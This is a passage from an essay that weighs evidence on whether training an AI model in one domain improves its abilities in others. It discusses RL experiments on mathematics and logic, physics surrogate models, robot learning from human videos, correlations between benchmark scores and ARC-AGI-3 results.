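Training on any subject improves mathematics, but logic and puzzles each improve much only when the model trains on that same subject. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the model's original training text contained a great deal of mathematics, so reinforcement learning on almost any subject brings that ability out. Logic problems of the kind they used, in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth, are probably much rarer in that text. If this explanation is right, the large gains in mathematics mostly reflect knowledge the model already had.

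The same caution applies to the science gains. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at 8 to 11% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. A model that scores worse than guessing is presumably failing to give a usable answer to many questions, so some of its improvement must come from giving usable answers more often.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. If both subjects strengthened the same process, the order would probably matter less.

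These experiments used small models and between 5,000 and about 20,000 problems per domain. Developers train their best models on far more varied tasks, and interference could be milder in those models because they are larger and have more capacity. But the studies are the most direct evidence available on whether training in one domain helps in others, and they support a modest version of premise 4. Habits such as checking cases seem to transfer, but most of a model's ability in an unfamiliar kind of problem still comes from practising that kind of problem.

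### Physics

Physical simulation should be a more favorable case for the argument, because its domains share laws as well as methods. The founders of Accelerated Understanding, a company that trains one model on several areas of physics, reportedly said in an interview that the model does better than separate models of the same size for each area. Summify's summary of the interview, *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, attributes this to principles the areas share, such as the conservation of energy. A company's description of its own product is weak evidence, but other researchers have published a controlled test of a similar claim.

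Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, trained one model on six data sets to predict the flow of air around cars and wings. They also trained a specialist model on each data set. All the models were the same size and trained for the same number of steps, so the joint model received about a sixth as much training on each data set as its specialist did. They tested every model on four new data sets: a simplified car, a submarine, a combat aircraft and a passenger plane. An error of 0 is perfect, and a model that predicts 0 everywhere has an error of 1.

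After eight examples from each new data set, the joint model's error was 0.09 for the submarine, compared with 0.33 for a model that started from random weights. Earlier training therefore helped a lot, but making it *varied* helped less, because the best specialist also reached 0.09. The joint model tied with the best specialist on the combat aircraft and beat it slightly on the other two. Its practical advantage is that it removes the need to choose a specialist, since the best one varied by target and nobody would know in advance which to choose.

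With no examples, the joint model was usually better than the specialists but still poor. On the passenger plane, its error was 0.90, worse than an untrained network's 0.81. So the model had learned something that made new cases quicker to learn, which fits the best version of premise 1, but it couldn't apply the laws of fluids to an unfamiliar plane without examples.

Zhou and colleagues call cars and aircraft different domains, as an engineer would, but for this argument they are closer to different tasks in one domain, because the same equations describe the flow around both. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (Roy, Tripura and colleagues, 2026) tested a more varied set of problems: flow in a cavity, radiation doses, stress in a metal part, a heat exchanger and the coolant in a nuclear reactor. One model handled all five, but models built for a single problem were more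 accurate on three of them.

Roy and colleagues' model has a shared core, plus a small part for each problem that converts its inputs and outputs. When they added a new problem, they trained only its small part. Their most useful contribution was to repeat this, as a control, with a core of random numbers of the same overall size. If the model learns the new problem equally well with a random core, it isn't reusing anything from the old ones. The learned core helped for some problems and amounts of data but not for others. A comparison like this would make studies of language models much more convincing.

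Roy and colleagues encountered a problem in physics similar to the one with answer formats. Correcting how a rival model received its coordinates cut its error on one problem from 59% to about 2%, with no change to what the model had learned.

Earlier training can even make a model worse at a later task. In one experiment in *PI-JEPA* (2026), a model learned first from unlabelled data on chemicals that spread and react, then from labelled examples of the same process. It did well with 100 labelled examples, but with 500 its error was 0.065, compared with 0.024 for a model trained from scratch.

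### Robots that learn from people

Robotics provides some evidence that varied training makes it easier to learn from an unfamiliar source. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a robot using videos of people doing household jobs. The people wore cameras on their heads, and the researchers converted their hand movements into the format the robot uses for its own arms. They then trained a robot model on these videos and on recordings of robots doing related jobs.

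In one task, the robot recordings showed only eggs going into cartons, while the human videos showed people sorting them by colour. The robot placed 57% of the eggs correctly when trained without the videos and 78% when trained with them. Adding the videos also raised its success at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71% in a kitchen that only the videos covered.

The videos were much less useful to models with little earlier training. According to Kareer and colleagues, the benefit appears only after a model has trained on enough different places, tasks and robot bodies. Without that variety, recordings of people and of robots formed separate groups in the models' internal representations. The groups overlapped more as the training became more varied.

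This result resembles the thresholds in the experiments with small networks, but on a messy real-world problem. It fits the idea that variety forces a model to represent what a job requires instead of which arm is doing it. The more varied training sets were also larger, though, so quantity may explain some of the effect. And sorting eggs is the same task whether a hand or a gripper does it, so transfer between bodies and kitchens is a much smaller step than transfer from household jobs to chemistry.

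### What correlated benchmark scores show

An AI model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto measured this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of about 80 language models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and extracted common factors from these, as psychologists do to find the general factor in people's test scores. The first factor explained about 80% of the variation between models, roughly twice as much as the general factor typically explains in people. The first three factors together explained about 97%.

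Epoch's Capabilities Index starts from a similar regularity. It assigns each model m one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model 14 points higher, about a year of progress at the recent rate, should score 80%. The formula puts all the benchmarks on the same scale, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. But Epoch assumes that a single number can describe each model's capability, so the index can't be evidence that only one ability exists.

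A large common factor seems to support a general process, and it would be awkward for the argument if there were none. But models differ enormously in how much their developers spent on them, and spending improves everything. Suppose that eight abilities have nothing in common inside the model, and that the training budget accounts for 80% of the variation in each. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.8, and the formula for the general factor gives

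$$\frac{1+7\times 0.8}{8}\approx 0.83$$

A common factor would explain 83% of the variation even though no process connects the abilities. Ruan and colleagues found a similar result. They also found that within a family of models from one developer, the first factor rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, which suggests that budgets are a large part of the explanation.

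Two abilities can also improve together in every model on the market simply because companies work on both at once. Most developers train on much the same parts of the internet, copy each other's methods, and tend to add programming exercises and maths problems together.

Developers' choices also affect the variation between models that the first factor doesn't explain. In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second factor, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that scored high on this factor were relatively good at long tasks that involve using software, and relatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images. A company can evidently make a model better at some kinds of tasks than others through its choice of training.

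To tell whether abilities in different domains share a process or only grow together, we have to change the training in one domain and keep everything else the same, as Li and Yang and their colleagues did. In their small models, the effects on other domains ranged from helpful to harmful, and were far less uniform than we would expect from the correlation between finished models.

### Uneven ability and thin knowledge

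A model that uses one process for every problem could still do better in some domains because it knows more about them. But if strong models worked this way, one would expect them to be reasonably good at problems that need little special knowledge, and they aren't always.

*PhysFieldBench* (2026) tests models on images of physical fields, such as maps of how a quantity varies across a surface, on a scale where 0 corresponds to guessing. An ordinary vision model trained separately on each task scored 70.4, so the images contain the information needed. Language models that accept images did poorly without such training, and two small ones scored 2.7 and −1.9. The best model varied with the type of field, which a single ranking of models by general ability would not predict.

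*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, reports that 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% on its questions about real experiments, while four models with extra training for science averaged 25.0%. This gap is consistent with broad training developing reasoning that narrow training doesn't. However, the general-purpose models include the largest and most expensive ones, and the paper notes that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialization from the effects of size or training.

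Unfamiliar problems are often hard for a model because it lacks facts, so its failures on them are weak evidence about how it reasons. A better test gives the model everything it needs and varies only how familiar the problem is.

In one test from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked language models to add numbers in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written 10. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. A person who understood carrying would also slow down and make more mistakes in base 9, but wouldn't need to have read thousands of base-9 sums to do it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models, which check their written work, may well add in base 9 without trouble. The experiment still shows what to look for. If a model's accuracy on a procedure depends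 on how common the inputs are, the model is relying at least partly on memorized cases.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions with puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, reached a similar conclusion about much newer systems. It argued in its analysis of its 2025 competition that AI reasoning was still tied to the model's knowledge in a way that human reasoning wasn't. It also argued that current methods could reliably master a domain if the model had enough knowledge of it and a program could check the answers. Yang and colleagues suspect something fairly similar about mathematics and logic.

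### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, ARC Prize released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so trying everything at random gives a very low score.

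ARC-AGI-3 is about as good a public test of premise 4 as there is, because each game supplies the facts needed to play it, so a model can't do well by knowing more. When the test was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize reported 62.7% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

The scores in March did not prove that such systems can't handle new problems, but it is less clear what has changed since then. Part of the answer is the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and keeps track of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of the game. ARC Prize regards the lower figure as the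 one to compare with other models.

Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so it already had the reasoning it needed for nearly perfect play. Only what it could remember or retrieve differed. Ngo imagined an agent like this, which reasons well but forgets what it is doing. This is a reason to be careful with other models' low scores too, since one missing skill can cause a poor result.

Practice on similar puzzles is the other obvious explanation. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games used for these scores, so developers can't train a model on the solutions, but they can study the published examples, generate thousands of similar games and train on those. There is a precedent with ARC Prize's older puzzles, which are grids of coloured squares that the model receives as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model used the correct colours for the numbers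 in its reasoning, though the prompt didn't mention colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

The result would still have some value if the model had trained on similar games. In the experiments with regression and remainders, small networks trained on enough variety learned a method that worked on new tasks of the same form. A model that had learned to explore any small game would have done something similar on a much larger scale. But its ability would be general only within a family of games. To support premise 4, the ability would have to come from training on tasks outside that family, or help the model with such tasks.

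The Epoch index shows no jump that would suggest Astra and its recent rivals acquired a new general process between March and September. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

### General methods and general training

Developers sometimes say where an ability came from, and they have been most explicit about mathematics. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, said OpenAI's result came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and giving the model more computing time, rather than from a narrow method for one task.

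Google said it had trained its model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving, given it a selection of good solutions to maths problems, and added some general advice on approaching olympiad questions. Even so, this system was more general than the one Google had used a year earlier, which included AlphaProof. AlphaProof worked only on mathematics and wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check.

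The trend from AlphaProof to Deep Think supports the argument, because a model that also writes letters and computer programs caught up with a system built for proofs. But "general-purpose" in Wei's statement refers to the training method, not the training material. A company can apply a general method to a million maths problems, and the resulting skill in mathematics would not be evidence of transfer. To judge transfer, we would need to know how much mathematics the model practised and how well it would have done without that practice, and OpenAI has not published either.
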